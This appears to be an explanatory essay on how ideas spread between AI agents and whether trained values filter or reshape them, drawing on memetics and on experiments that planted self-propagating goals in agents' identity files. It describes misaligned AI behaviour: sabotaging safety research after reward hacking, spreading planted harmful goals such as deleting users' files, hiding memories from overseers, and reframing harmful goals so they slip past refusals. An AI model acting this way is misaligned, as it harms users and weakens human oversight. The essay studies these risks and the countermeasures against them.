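# Do trained values act as attractors that filter which ideas spread between AI agents?

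## How ideas pass between AI agents, and what trained values are

An AI agent is a language model that can work through a task in many steps, use software tools, and read and send messages. Agents now hand jobs to other agents, work in teams on shared code and meet on social networks built for them, so a goal given to one agent can reach many others without any person repeating it. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) bred ideas that lead an agent to pass them on, and tracked them through small teams and long chains of agents. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) sent ordinary texts down chains of language models and measured how the texts changed. Both studies bear on whether the preferences a model gets from training can stop or alter the ideas it relays. That depends on where an agent stores the ideas it receives and on what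 the model learned in training.

### What an agent keeps and what it loses

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its knowledge and habits are stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers that change during training but not during ordinary use. Its only other source of information is its context, which consists of the conversation so far, any documents and tool results, and the reply it is writing. *Context windows*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, compares the context to "working memory" and distinguishes it from the data the model learned from. The context is lost when the session ends.

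An agent's context begins with standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, in which whoever set up the agent describes its role, tools and limits. The surrounding software resends these instructions every turn, so they affect each reply, while a message from an hour ago may not.

Agents need to retain information between sessions to be of much use on long jobs, so they usually write notes to files, which the software puts into the context of the next session. OpenClaw, a popular program for running agents, works this way. According to its memory documentation, the model remembers only what is saved to disk, and "there is no hidden state". OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists the files. AGENTS.md holds operating rules, USER.md holds the user's preferences, MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions, and a dated file holds each day's notes. SOUL.md holds the agent's persona, tone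 and boundaries.

SOUL.md is an identity file that the agent can edit and that the software loads into its standing instructions at each start. The default text, in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, includes the line "Each session, you wake up fresh" and invites the agent to update the file as it learns who it is, provided it tells the user. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which describes the same system, adds that OpenClaw inserts the workspace files into the context on every turn, up to a default limit of 20,000 characters per file. A sentence that gets into SOUL.md is therefore part of the agent's instructions from then on, rather than just another incoming message.

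*ZoneClaw* (2026), a proposal for protecting such files from attack, represents the context at the start of a session as C₀ = W ∥ u, the persistent files W followed by the user's instruction u. A wipe clears whatever came after, except for what the agent wrote into W. So only the weights and the files carry over to the next session, and the agent can rewrite just the files.

An agent's memory also gets rewritten in the middle of a job. When a conversation nears the maximum context size, the software has the model summarize it, then replaces the conversation with the summary. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* calls this step compaction and warns that it may drop details. The wording of an idea can therefore change within one agent before the idea reaches another.

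### What training puts in

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to continue an enormous body of text that includes news articles, computer code, forum arguments and stories. A pretrained model can imitate almost any kind of writer, helpful or vicious. In fine-tuning, developers show the model examples of good replies, or score the replies it produces, and adjust its weights to make the preferred kind of reply more likely. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that makes the model less likely to help with dangerous requests, to deceive, or to act against the people it works for.

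Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Their theory tries to explain, among other things, why narrow training can have wide effects. Anthropic's shorter account, *The persona selection model*, reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. According to the theory, the model had learned what sort of character cheats. The theory's proponents are confident that it captures an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure that it is complete or that it will hold for models with much longer fine-tuning.

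Good behaviour can carry over in the same way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Anthropic, 2026) describes training a Claude model on a small set of chats in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas. The model's rate of misbehaviour then fell to zero on a test where it had to handle a dilemma itself and could use tools to act on its decision, although the training chats involved no tools. Made-up documents about the company's principles and stories about AIs behaving admirably also helped, and the improvement lasted through later rounds of training. This matters for messages between agents because it shows that a value trained in one setting can guide behaviour in another, though it doesn't show that every value will.

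Trained values are the stable preferences and refusals that a model acquires through fine-tuning, including safety training. This definition concerns behaviour and implies nothing about inner experience. For example, a model's refusal to help disable a fire alarm is a trained value if it persists however the request is worded, whoever sends it and whatever notes are in the context. If the model refuses only when its standing instructions forbid the act, the refusal comes from those instructions, and someone who edits them can remove it.

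Researchers can separate the effects of training from those of an agent's files by running the same files with a different model, or the same model with different files. Papadopoulos and colleagues planted a self-propagating idea (one that leads the agent adopting it to pass it on) in the identity file of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model refused the planted instructions, deleted them and warned the agent it was supposed to win over. Since the model acted against the instructions in its file, training is the likely source of the refusal.

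A practical reason to define values by what a model does is that little is public about how companies instil them. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture on building "traits, values, and manner into the weights", describes the practice as largely unexplored in public research as of mid-2026. Companies mostly publish statements of intent. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out at length the values that Anthropic wants Claude to have, and concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always match them.

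Their document is unusually specific about how Claude should treat other agents. When one Claude model directs others, they should treat it much as they would treat a business or a person giving them work. The directing model should treat the results they return as information, and it isn't bound by any instructions in them. The same goes for messages from an outside agent, which Claude may treat with suspicion if the agent shows ill intent. If the training worked as planned, Claude therefore gives more weight to instructions from an agent directing it than to those from subordinates or outside agents. Even a legitimate superior gets less benefit of the doubt the more harmful its instructions could be.

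### Three routes to the next agent

A hop is the passage of an idea from one agent to the next. The simplest way to pass on an idea is to forward its exact text. An agent may choose to do this, or the software may do it automatically. For example, some systems give agents a shared memory that stores incoming text word for word. In that case, the model's values don't affect whether the text is copied, only what the next agent does with it. An idea can also include instructions for copying itself. One that Papadopoulos and colleagues bred placed its text between two markers and included an instruction to copy everything between them.

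An agent can instead restate the idea in new words, as people do when they pass on news. Perez and colleagues isolated this route with a transmission chain, in which each participant receives the previous one's output and passes on its own version. In their notation, textᵢ₊₁ = LLM(task, textᵢ), meaning that each new text depends on a fixed task, such as "rephrase this", and on the text just before it. Only the first model reads the original, so a detail lost at the third step stays lost unless a later model happens to put it back. They pointed out that companies fine-tune models against toxic text with single replies in mind, and that there had been little study of how toxicity changes over many retellings.

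The remaining route is through files. A sender can write an idea into a document that the whole team uses, or a receiver can save it in its own notes. Either way, the idea can reach an agent that wasn't running when the message was sent, including a later session of the same agent. This route determines when and where the idea reappears, but not its wording, since a file may hold the exact text or a paraphrase.

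Where it turns up makes a large difference. In the chain experiments of Papadopoulos and colleagues, two agents met for a short exchange of messages, and each then lost its conversation and kept its files. The ideas in question told agents to carry out some concrete act, such as creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency, and the team had bred them mainly on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind today's best. The results split by the file in which the carrying agent had stored the idea:

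| Where the carrier kept the idea | Share of attempts | Passed on successfully | Failed because of the carrier | Failed because of the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Ideas kept outside SOUL.md, the agent's identity file, mostly failed to spread because the agent carrying them overlooked or dismissed the instruction to spread them and never raised the subject. An agent sees its identity file every time it starts, but an ordinary note influences it only if it opens the note and takes it seriously. Even when an attempt got past the carrier, it failed with the receiver about 45% of the time, compared with about 29% for ideas kept in SOUL.md.

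### One instruction, three receivers

In an invented example, a coordinating agent at a factory has picked up the goal "cut costs, even by skipping safety checks" and sends it to three other agents. The scheduling agent forwards the message unchanged. The purchasing agent refuses the goal and tells nobody. The inspection agent accepts the goal and writes it into its notes, but passes it on as "cut costs where it is safe".

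One step later, the scheduling agent's contacts have received the harmful goal in full, and the purchasing agent's contacts haven't heard of it. The inspection agent's contacts have received a goal that almost any manager would approve, with no sign that the original was about skipping checks.

The purchasing agent's refusal is an example of filtering, in which a receiver refuses an idea or fails to pass it on, so fewer agents carry it. Filtering doesn't change the copies that get through elsewhere. The inspection agent instead reshaped the idea, accepting it but changing its content when storing or retelling it. Reshaping can change the goal that agents carry while the number of carriers stays the same or even rises. An investigator who only counted the agents talking about cutting costs would therefore miss the inspection agent's change, and one who only read the messages still in circulation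 would miss the purchasing agent's refusal.

Neither word implies a particular cause. The purchasing agent might have stayed silent because it was busy; Papadopoulos and colleagues often saw agents forget to pass on an idea when they had coding work to do. Or it might have refused because its standing instructions ruled out any change to safety procedures. There is good reason to credit trained values only if the refusal persists when the workload and the instructions change. Reshaping doesn't imply a particular direction either. An agent that shortened the message to "skip the safety checks" would also be reshaping it.

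A model trained to be helpful and to avoid harm might be expected to produce the inspection agent's version. A request to skip safety checks calls for much more suspicion than a request to save money, which has an ordinary business reason behind it. The milder sentence keeps the part that such a model would help with and drops the rest. If many models did the same from many different harmful starting points, "cut costs where it is safe" would be an attractor, a version of an idea toward which successive retellings tend to move. The question is whether trained values pull goals relayed between agents toward benign versions, merely block some of them, or let the harmful ones through intact.

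Two views of how ideas spread predict different outcomes in the factory. The replicator view treats ideas as things that get copied and selected. On this view, the scheduling agent's exact copy competes with the inspection agent's milder one, and whichever wording agents pass on more often becomes the common one, whether or not it is harmful. The attraction view holds that each receiver rebuilds an idea from its own dispositions. If most of the receivers share the inspection agent's training, even the exact copy should drift toward "cut costs where it is safe" after being passed on enough times.

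## The replicator view: ideas that are copied and selected

A replicator is something whose copies take their form from the original. Variants compete, and those that produce more copies become more common. Genes are the usual example, and Dawkins (1976) argued in *Memes*, the last chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, that ideas are another. He shortened a Greek root for imitation to "meme" and listed tunes, catch-phrases, clothes fashions and ways of building arches as examples. Memes pass from brain to brain by imitation, some more often than others. Dawkins concluded that a cultural trait may have evolved simply because it is copied readily, whether or not it helps anyone's genes.

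In Dawkins's account, successful replicators have longevity, fecundity and copying fidelity. Longevity is how long a copy lasts, which matters little for any single copy. Dawkins's memory of "Auld Lang Syne" would die with him, but the song would survive on paper and in other people's memories. Fecundity, the number of copies made, matters much more. Copying fidelity is how closely each copy matches its source, and here Dawkins admitted to being on "shaky ground". Scientists who hear an idea usually change it before passing it on, as Dawkins had done with the biologist Robert Trivers's ideas in the same book. He proposed counting as the meme only what everyone who holds the idea has in common, such as the core of Darwin's theory. This makes copying faithful partly by definition, and the anthropologist Dan Sperber has objected that people mostly rebuild ideas rather than copy them.

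Dawkins gives an example of how selection between variants could work in a note he added in 1989. Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but almost everyone sings "For the sake of auld lang syne". Dawkins guesses that the hard "s" and "k" of "sake" carry across a noisy room, so a child who doesn't know the words picks up the wrong line even when most of the singers have it right. On this account, the altered line spreads even though nobody prefers it or gains from it.

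### Ideas that spread without serving their hosts

In *Memes and the Exploitation of Imagination*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1990) argued that there is "no necessary connection" between how well an idea replicates and how much good it does the people who hold it. He granted that the two usually go together, since people who couldn't pick out helpful ideas would not have survived, and thought the theory interesting only for the exceptions. A conspiracy theory has a built-in answer to the complaint that it lacks evidence, which is that the conspirators are powerful enough to hide it. A chain letter describes the terrible fates of people who broke the chain. Both counteract the judgement that would otherwise stop them from spreading, so Dennett expected conspiracy theories to persist whether or not they are true.

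This does not mean that ideas are generally harmful. Dennett elsewhere classified ideas as biologists classify organisms that live on others: parasites lower their host's fitness, commensals leave it unchanged and mutualists raise it. The replicator view allows for all three, and predicts only that an idea's effect on its host does not determine whether it spreads.

The psychologist Susan Blackmore (2024), in *Gene and Meme*, uses the European witch trials as an example of parasitism. Between forty and fifty thousand people were executed, and historians have long struggled to explain why the trials kept spreading. Hofhuis and Boudry, whose work Blackmore relies on, looked for someone who benefited from the mass trials in the German city of Trier. They found that the persecutors made no money, the proceedings were slow and expensive, and everyone involved suffered. They concluded that the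 beliefs about witches had been shaped by their own spread, with no designer and no real beneficiary. This argument by elimination depends on how thorough the search for beneficiaries was, and it doesn't directly show that one version of the belief outcompeted another.

In an earlier essay, *The meme's eye view*, Blackmore suggests that the first things our ancestors imitated were probably useful, like new ways of hunting or preparing food. Once people could imitate, other habits could spread the same way without being useful. Something similar could happen with agents. Developers give them memory and messaging to help with work, and the same channels will carry anything that agents are inclined to pass on.

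### Why agents may suit the view better than people do

Copying fidelity was the weak point in Dawkins's account, and it is where agents differ most from people, because agents and their software can pass on exact text. Blackmore distinguishes between copying a product and copying the instructions for making it. Someone who learns a song by ear copies the product, including the singer's mistakes. A factory that presses every disc from one master works from instructions, so a scratch on one disc isn't copied to the next. An identity file such as SOUL.md resembles the master disc, because an agent that garbles an idea in conversation still has the full text on file and can send it intact to the next agent.

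Thousands of agents may share the same weights, which makes them far more alike than people are. A wording that persuades one agent therefore has a good chance of persuading the others, provided their instructions and tasks are similar. This uniformity can also stop an idea from spreading, because if one agent reliably refuses it, the rest probably will too.

Writers on memes anticipated some of this. Dawkins noted in 1989 that networked computers were bound to host self-replicating patterns. Two computer viruses had already infected his own hard disc. Dennett remarked in 1990 that ideas still had to pass through a human mind at some point, but that non-human evaluators might one day select them. Blackmore now suggests that digital information may be becoming a third replicator, after genes and memes, as machines copy, vary and select it without human control.

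Agents that can copy exactly often paraphrase instead, and experiments on exact copying have to establish when a harmful goal escapes rewording.

### How many agents an idea has to reach

Suppose an agent carrying an idea meets k agents that don't yet have it, and that each meeting passes the idea on with probability p. The carrier then produces k × p new carriers on average. If that number is above 1, each generation of carriers is larger than the last, and if it is below 1 the idea dies out. The idea therefore grows when

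k > 1/p,

which is the rough condition that Papadopoulos and colleagues give for their chains of agents. Epidemiologists use the same product, under the name "reproduction number", to judge whether an outbreak will grow.

They found a 55% success rate for ideas kept in SOUL.md, which makes 1/p about 1.8, so two meetings per carrier are enough for growth. For ideas kept in other files, the success rate was 17%, so growth takes six meetings per carrier.

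If half the agents in the population run a model that always refuses, p falls from 55% to about 27% for an idea kept in SOUL.md, and the number of meetings needed for the idea to keep spreading rises from two to four. That makes little difference on a busy network. Where each carrier meets a hundred others, refusals have to bring p below 1% to stop the spread, so a model that refuses nine harmful ideas out of ten may protect itself quite well but do little to protect its network.

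The calculation assumes that p stays the same from hop to hop and that carriers keep meeting agents new to the idea. The first assumption held up fairly well for the ideas that Papadopoulos and colleagues bred to make agents carry out some action. Success dipped at the second hop and then stayed roughly level. But p can depend on the kind of network. The team built a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for agents, where ideas traveled through posts instead of direct messages. The breeding method that had worked before failed there, apparently because agents trusted posts less and unrelated posts diluted the message. On the real Moltbook, the team found several attempts to start self-propagating ideas but no sign of great success. So a network that gives an idea more contacts may also lower p.

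### How much miscopying an idea can survive

The 1/p condition covers the number of carriers but not whether they still carry the same idea. A model that the chemist Manfred Eigen developed in 1971 for anything that copies itself with errors can help with this. Researchers have since used it for RNA viruses, cancer cells and the immune system, according to *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*. Its best-known result is the error threshold. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) defines this as the mutation rate above which a population loses its favoured variant because harmful mutations are too frequent. The variant can disappear even though it reproduces faster than every rival.

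*Cancer quasispecies and stem-like adaptive aneuploidy* gives the growth rate of a variant's exact copies as

W = QA − D,

where A is the rate at which the variant makes copies, Q is the probability that a copy is exact, and D is the rate at which copies disappear. To persist, the variant needs a W higher than the average growth rate of its rivals. If every version disappears at the same rate, D cancels out. Writing S for the number of copies the variant makes for each one that a rival makes, the condition becomes

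S × Q > 1.

Take a harmful goal that agents pass on three times as often as its rivals, so S = 3. If a quarter of the copies are exact, S × Q = 0.75 and the goal is lost. If half are exact, S × Q = 1.5 and it persists. The shares can be followed round by round. If x is the original's share of all versions in circulation, its share in the next round is SQx / (Sx + 1 − x). The top line counts exact new copies of the original and the bottom line counts new copies of everything. Starting from a population in which every agent has the original:

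| Round | Share still exact, Q = 0.25 | Share still exact, Q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 32% |
| 4 | 5% | 29% |
| Long run | 0% | 25% |

Even in the favourable case, three quarters of the copies in circulation end up altered. The long-run share of unaltered copies is (SQ − 1)/(S − 1), which reaches 100% only if copying is perfect.

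Longer ideas are also harder to copy intact. If an idea has L parts and each survives a retelling with probability q, the whole idea survives with probability Q = q^L. With S = 3 and q = 0.99, S × Q is above 1 for ideas with up to 109 parts and below 1 for longer ones. A slogan can therefore survive much more paraphrasing than a long, exact plan, which needs nearly word-for-word copying.

These calculations assume that altered copies never turn back into the original and that every alteration matters. Bull and colleagues show that the threshold shifts when either assumption fails. The second assumption routinely fails for ideas, because different wordings, such as "skip the safety checks" and "don't bother with the inspections", can mean the same thing. Q should therefore measure how often the meaning survives, which is usually more often than the wording does. The first assumption fails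 if receivers tend to restore what an earlier agent dropped, and then a goal can persist even when copying looks too inaccurate to sustain it.

Bull and colleagues also distinguish the error threshold from extinction, in which the whole population dies. For agents, a harmful goal can therefore disappear while its milder descendants keep spreading as fast as before.

### Misaligned values in long-term memory

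The replicator argument can apply without an outside attacker. Alex Mallen's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (Redwood Research, May 2025) describes such a case, in which agents' memory persists across many tasks, perhaps for as long as the model is in use.

Suppose a model behaves well in nearly all situations, but in a few it forms a long-term goal that its developers wouldn't want. Most passing inclinations leave no trace, but a goal that involves influencing the future gives the instance that has it a reason to leave a note for later instances. Some of those read the note, adopt the goal and write more notes, so a rare disposition becomes common. Mallen's example is an AI that dislikes how its developer handles AI welfare. It usually makes only a trivial protest, but occasionally it writes a memory, in a form people can't read, that inclines future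 instances to care more about the issue. After enough rounds, the concern might be strong enough to motivate tampering with future models' training data.

Tests before release could easily miss this, because the disposition was rare or absent then. Testers could invent a large memory bank, but its notes wouldn't have gone through months of selection. Mallen suggests several ways to interrupt the process, such as giving groups of instances separate memories, deleting memories periodically, and having a copy of the model without access to the memories monitor the others.

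A good objection to the idea that selection among text memories could produce power-seeking is that training also selects for dispositions, and much more strongly, because it scores huge numbers of attempts and changes the weights directly. A text memory doesn't change the weights, and it has to influence a model that has already been through safety training. If its benefits take months to appear, it also goes through few rounds of selection, so memories that help with the next task should outcompete those that serve a long-term plan. If training hasn't produced a power-seeking model, then, text memories probably won't either, and the first bad habits to spread through them should be ones already familiar from training, such as sloppy work and cheating on tests.

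The reply to this objection is that deployment differs from training. A training episode ends and its work is thrown away, so a long-term goal has little to act on. An agent in use may return to the same project for months, and what it writes today affects what later instances do. The objection is also weaker if developers guard against such goals during training but neglect them afterwards, or if agents start learning on the job through changes to their weights.

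For text memories and current models, the objection still seems stronger, though by less than it once did. Mallen called the risk speculative in 2025 because it had no clear example. Since then, Papadopoulos and colleagues have shown that agents can pass on planted goals through their files, and that Gemini 3 Flash agents would adopt an ideology of AI supremacy. But the team had to breed that ideology on purpose, and Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all resisted it. None of this shows a harmful goal arising in an agent's own notes and spreading from there.

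### When ideas no longer need human hosts

The 2026 essay *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* argues that human culture has a check on its worst ideas. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, Nongqawuse, prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise, bring better cattle and drive out the British. A cattle disease was already spreading, which made the prophecy more believable. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved within a year or so. Nobody holds the belief now because it died with the community that held it.

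The essay compares this to a trade-off in epidemiology. A pathogen that kills its hosts too quickly has little time to infect others, so selection limits how deadly it becomes. This limit doesn't apply to a species the pathogen infects only by accident. A virus that circulates among bats can be extremely deadly to people because it doesn't depend on them to spread. Ideas have always depended on people to spread, but if they come to spread mainly between AI systems, the survival of the people they affect will no longer limit which ideas succeed.

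In an early and harmless case from May 2024, Google's AI advised people to add glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off, repeating an old Reddit joke. A journalist tried it and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing the article as a reason to use an eighth of a cup of glue. The recipe spread quite well for a while without human cooks, who would never have adopted it.

One reader of *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* objected that most of the world's ideas don't depend on Xhosa people for their survival either, yet the Xhosa now number more than nine million. Another asked why ideas that don't need a group should become hostile to it instead of "merely indifferent". That objection is right about selection. Removing a penalty for harming people doesn't create a reward for it, so ideas circulating among AI systems should drift with respect to human welfare, some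 helping and some hurting.

Indifference is still dangerous if the ideas compete for something people need. The essay suggests that mass self-destruction is less likely than the success of ideas that persuade people to pour resources into spreading them through AI. Selection would then favour the harm, because these ideas spread by using resources taken from people.

People are also still part of the environment, for now. They pay for the computers, decide which agents to run and shut down those that misbehave. This works like the old check, but on AI hosts, because an idea that makes its agent useless tends to get the agent switched off. It gives little protection against ideas whose harm is slow or hard to trace. The old check was never complete either. Dennett quotes Dawkins's observation that even a suicidal idea can spread if a well-publicized martyrdom inspires others to follow.

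### Trained values as part of what selects

On the replicator view, a model's trained values are part of the environment in which ideas compete, and they help to set p for each variant. Dawkins wrote that selection favours memes that exploit their cultural environment, and Dennett described an "arms race" between the filters people use on ideas and the tricks that get past them. The purchasing agent in the factory example refused to skip safety checks, but it might accept a variant in which head office has found some of the checks redundant. If such a variant appears, it will spread where the original couldn't, and the agent's refusal will have changed which harmful version is common without stopping the harm.

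Papadopoulos and colleagues deliberately bred variants of this kind by having a language model write new ones after seeing which earlier ones had done best. One of their ideas was that agents should delete files from a user's home directory, and the successful version described this as clearing up after the previous user of a shared machine. The experiment shows that such variants exist, but it doesn't show that agents would find them by chance. The team did find some evidence of ideas adapting on their own over longer chains.

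Adaptation also needs a variant that works. The team never got an idea for stealing secrets to spread among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, although it had some success on Gemini 3 Flash. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, they failed even when the idea called for a harmless action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated self-replication as wrong in itself. That value is hard to adapt to, because a new excuse for the action doesn't hide the request to pass the idea on. A variant could drop the request and rely on agents repeating the idea because it seems useful, but then it would spread only as far as agents kept finding it useful.

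## The attraction view: receivers rebuild what they hear

Sperber objects to the replicator view on the grounds that ideas are rarely copied exactly. His book *Explaining Culture* (1996) describes culture as chains in which a thought leads someone to produce something public, such as speech or a drawing, which then leads to a thought in someone else. According to a passage quoted in *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution*, rival theories share the "crucial defect" of taking replication as the basic process and treating changes as accidents. In *An Epidemiology of Representations* (2005), Sperber said that communication is "not a xerox machine copying contents from one mind to another".

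If receivers all tend to change an idea in the same direction, that direction matters more than the error rate that the error threshold depends on.

### When a resemblance is a copy

Sperber (2000), in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture*, gives three conditions for one thing, B, to be a replica of another, A. A must be a cause of B, B must resemble A in the relevant respects, and the process that produces B must get from A the information that makes B resemble it.

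He argued that most cultural transmission fails the requirement that the likeness come from the original. For example, when one person's laugh triggers another's, the two sound alike, but the second person already knew how to laugh.

Sperber and Claidière (2008) point out in *Defining and explaining culture* that children in the same community hear quite different sets of sentences but end up with very similar grammars. If the sentences don't determine the grammar, some of the similarity has to come from the children. Sperber and Claidière extend this to all cultural learning, arguing that what people see and hear is generally not enough to determine what they come to think, so they fill the gaps with knowledge they already have. One person can therefore get an idea from another and end up with nearly the same idea without copying much of it.

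Agents can meet Sperber's conditions more easily than people can. When the scheduling agent in the factory example forwards "cut costs, even by skipping safety checks" word for word, all the information in the new message comes from the old one. In the inspection agent's "cut costs where it is safe", only the part about cost came from the sender. If ten inspection agents running the same model all wrote that sentence, an observer might think they had copied it from one another, even though each had produced it independently from the same training.

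In *More Memetic Misunderstandings*, a talk defending the meme concept, Tyler replies that copying needn't include every detail. Someone who retells a joke and laughs at the end has inherited the idea of laughing there, though not the particular sound. Tyler also thinks Sperber asks too much of memetics by wanting evidence that copying shapes most of culture, with psychological dispositions as a minor background factor. Tyler counts those dispositions among the things that decide which memes succeed. His answer about laughter is fair, but if only the gist of an idea passes between people, a theory of how ideas spread still has to explain where the rest comes from and whether everyone supplies the same thing.

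### Dawkins's paper boat

In his foreword to Blackmore's *The Meme Machine* (1999), Dawkins answered the complaint that ideas change too much in the telling to behave like genes by imagining two lines of children. In one, the first child draws a Chinese junk, and each child after that copies the previous child's drawing. In the other, the first child learns to fold a paper junk by watching a demonstration, then demonstrates it to the next.

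The drawings soon stop looking like a boat, but the paper boats do much better. A child may forget a step and ruin everything that follows, but small slips don't build up. Suppose the corners are meant to meet at the exact centre of the sheet and a child misses by a few millimetres. The next child can see that the centre was the target and folds there. Dawkins concluded that the children pass on instructions, and that instructions of this sort are "self-normalizing", so errors in carrying them out don't get into the next copy.

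Sperber answered that the child sees only hands and paper, not instructions, and has to infer what the folder was trying to do. This inference depends on knowing that people usually act with an aim and that a centre is a likelier target than a point just to the left of it. The child would have to interpret spoken instructions too. The child corrects the sloppy fold by using knowledge that the demonstration didn't supply, so Dawkins's best example of faithful transmission doesn't meet Sperber's requirement that the likeness come from the original.

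Both men expect the boats to stay recognizable, but they disagree about why, and their explanations lead to different predictions about other ideas. Scott-Phillips (2017), in *A simple (experimental) demonstration that cultural evolution is not replicative, but reconstructive*, ran one of Sperber's thought experiments as a real experiment to contrast the two explanations. He concluded that normal cultural transmission is reconstructive. If stability came from replication, we would have to explain how people copy so well, whereas with reconstruction we have to explain why people find some types of item easy to produce again and others hard. People redraw a slightly crooked five-pointed star as a star because they know how to draw one, but they have no such knowledge to help them redraw a meaningless scribble.

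The same repair could help or hinder a harmful goal. An agent might receive an instruction to skip some checks, with the word specifying which checks missing. If it expects ordinary management decisions, it might assume that the sender meant redundant checks. If it has many notes about avoiding inspectors, it might fill in "safety" and so restore a harmful goal that the message no longer contained.

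Strachan, Curioni and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the relative contributions of copying and reconstruction processes*, note that a stable chain fits both accounts, because a receiver who would have rebuilt the same thing anyway looks just like a faithful copier. They propose using demonstrations that differ from what the learner should do. For example, a tennis coach slows down and exaggerates a serve to make it easier to follow. A student who copies it will serve slowly, while one who reconstructs it will serve at match speed. They tried the method on people learning a short piece of music from a player who was either teaching or performing, and found that it could separate the two accounts. In a chain of agents, the equivalent is to start with a goal far from anything the model would write unprompted, because a goal like "cut costs where it is safe" could survive through either process.

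How much people copy also depends on what they are passing on. In *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?*, Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) contrast stories told aloud, which vary a lot between tellings, with first names, which parents copy almost unchanged. For names, selection matters more than reconstruction. The anthropologist Scott Atran had gone further in *The Trouble with Memes*, calling faithful transmission the exception. Acerbi and Mesoudi's position seems safer for agents, because they can paraphrase a message at one step and paste it at the next.

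### What an attractor is

Sperber and Claidière give the example of a foreign stew that becomes popular in a new place, though hardly anyone follows the recipe exactly. Mostly without noticing, cooks change the proportions in the same direction, toward the local style of cooking, until the adjusted stew is the one people think of and eat. The new recipe can be stable even if cooks don't copy each other accurately, because they all adjust it toward the same taste.

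The local version of the stew is an attractor. In a passage of *Explaining Culture* that Buskell (2017) quotes in *What are cultural attractors?*, Sperber calls an attractor "an abstract, statistical construct, like a mutation rate". He denied that it is a force. An attractor exists when changes tend to go toward some point and cluster around it, but something else has to explain why they do. If harmful goals became milder, the explanation would be whatever makes each agent soften the message, not the attractor itself.

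Buskell finds that researchers use "attractor" to mean four different things: a pattern in how individuals change what they receive, a point around which versions cluster, a version that is becoming more common, or the mix of versions at which a population settles. These often coincide when reconstruction is the only process involved. They can differ when people also prefer to learn from certain others, as in the models that combine attraction with selection. For example, "cut costs where it is safe" could become more common among factory agents because they keep rewriting harsher messages into it or because they forward it more often. The only way to tell whether agents are rewriting is to compare each message with the one before it.

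The idea has also been used more loosely. After a talk by Dennett in Paris in 2012, Sperber suggested a truce in which "a meme is an attractor". *Daniel Dennett* (2013), a blog post about the talk by a defender of memetics, called the suggestion daft because memes move about and attractors are the places they move toward. Sperber's own 1996 definition supports this objection.

Some causes of attraction are psychological, such as receivers' shared habits of memory and inference, background knowledge, tastes and interests. Sperber and Claidière mention that people remember a foreign word with the sounds of their own language, and a story without its irrelevant details. Buskell distinguishes these influences, which affect what people learn, from motives, which affect what they choose to do with it. His example of a practice spread by motives, taken from the anthropologist Olivier Morin, is the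 Manchu haircut, a shaved head with a braid at the back. China's Qing rulers made it compulsory on pain of death, which explains its spread without appeal to memory or taste.

Other causes are in the environment, and Sperber's school calls them ecological. For example, people don't make clay pots where there is no clay. Claidière and Sperber (2024), in *Cultural Attractors*, give the example of dry stone walls, which people in many parts of the world build without mortar. Each stone poses a different problem, so builders can learn only so much by imitation, and gravity and the shapes of the stones determine the rest. Miton, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Motor constraints influence cultural evolution of rhythm*, designed an experiment to test this kind of cause. Participants passed rhythms along chains by drumming, and the team predicted that the distance between the drums would change which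 rhythms evolved.

For an agent, trained values and general knowledge are psychological factors. Environmental factors include limits on message length, caps on how much of an identity file the software loads, and any shared memory that stores text word for word. A system prompt that requires an agent to relay everything it receives is a little like the Qing edict. So even if relayed goals drift toward milder wording, trained values are only one possible cause. A length limit that cuts off the last clause of "cut costs, even by skipping safety checks" would have a similar effect.

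### A human chain that stayed with a bad solution

The theory doesn't imply that attractors are good. Healers in many unrelated cultures have practised bloodletting. In an experiment in the United States, where people don't practise it, a story about an accidental cut turned into one about bloodletting as people retold it.

Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, tested whether an appealing but wasteful idea can persist even when people see how well it works. They arranged 480 people in 40 chains, each with four generations of three. The task was to feed nine plants in a virtual field with up to sixteen nutrients. A blue nutrient cost 2 units, a yellow one 6 and a red one 10. The best solution was to give each plant one blue nutrient, for a total of 18 units. The colours of the plants did not affect the score.

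Each person made six attempts, saw a noisy score after each, and then wrote advice for the next generation. From the second generation on, participants saw the advice and final scores of the three people before them and chose one to learn from. The plants were all grey in half the chains and coloured in the other half. The colours suggested feeding red plants red nutrients and purple plants a mixture of red and blue.

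With grey plants, the score of the solution passed on rose by about 17 points a generation, from roughly 660, and its cost fell. With coloured plants, the score rose by under 3 points, which the team could not distinguish from no change, and the cost stayed at around five times the minimum. The most common solution in the coloured chains was to match and mix the colours. It made up 38 of the 240 solutions that participants passed on, while no solution in the grey chains appeared more than seven times.

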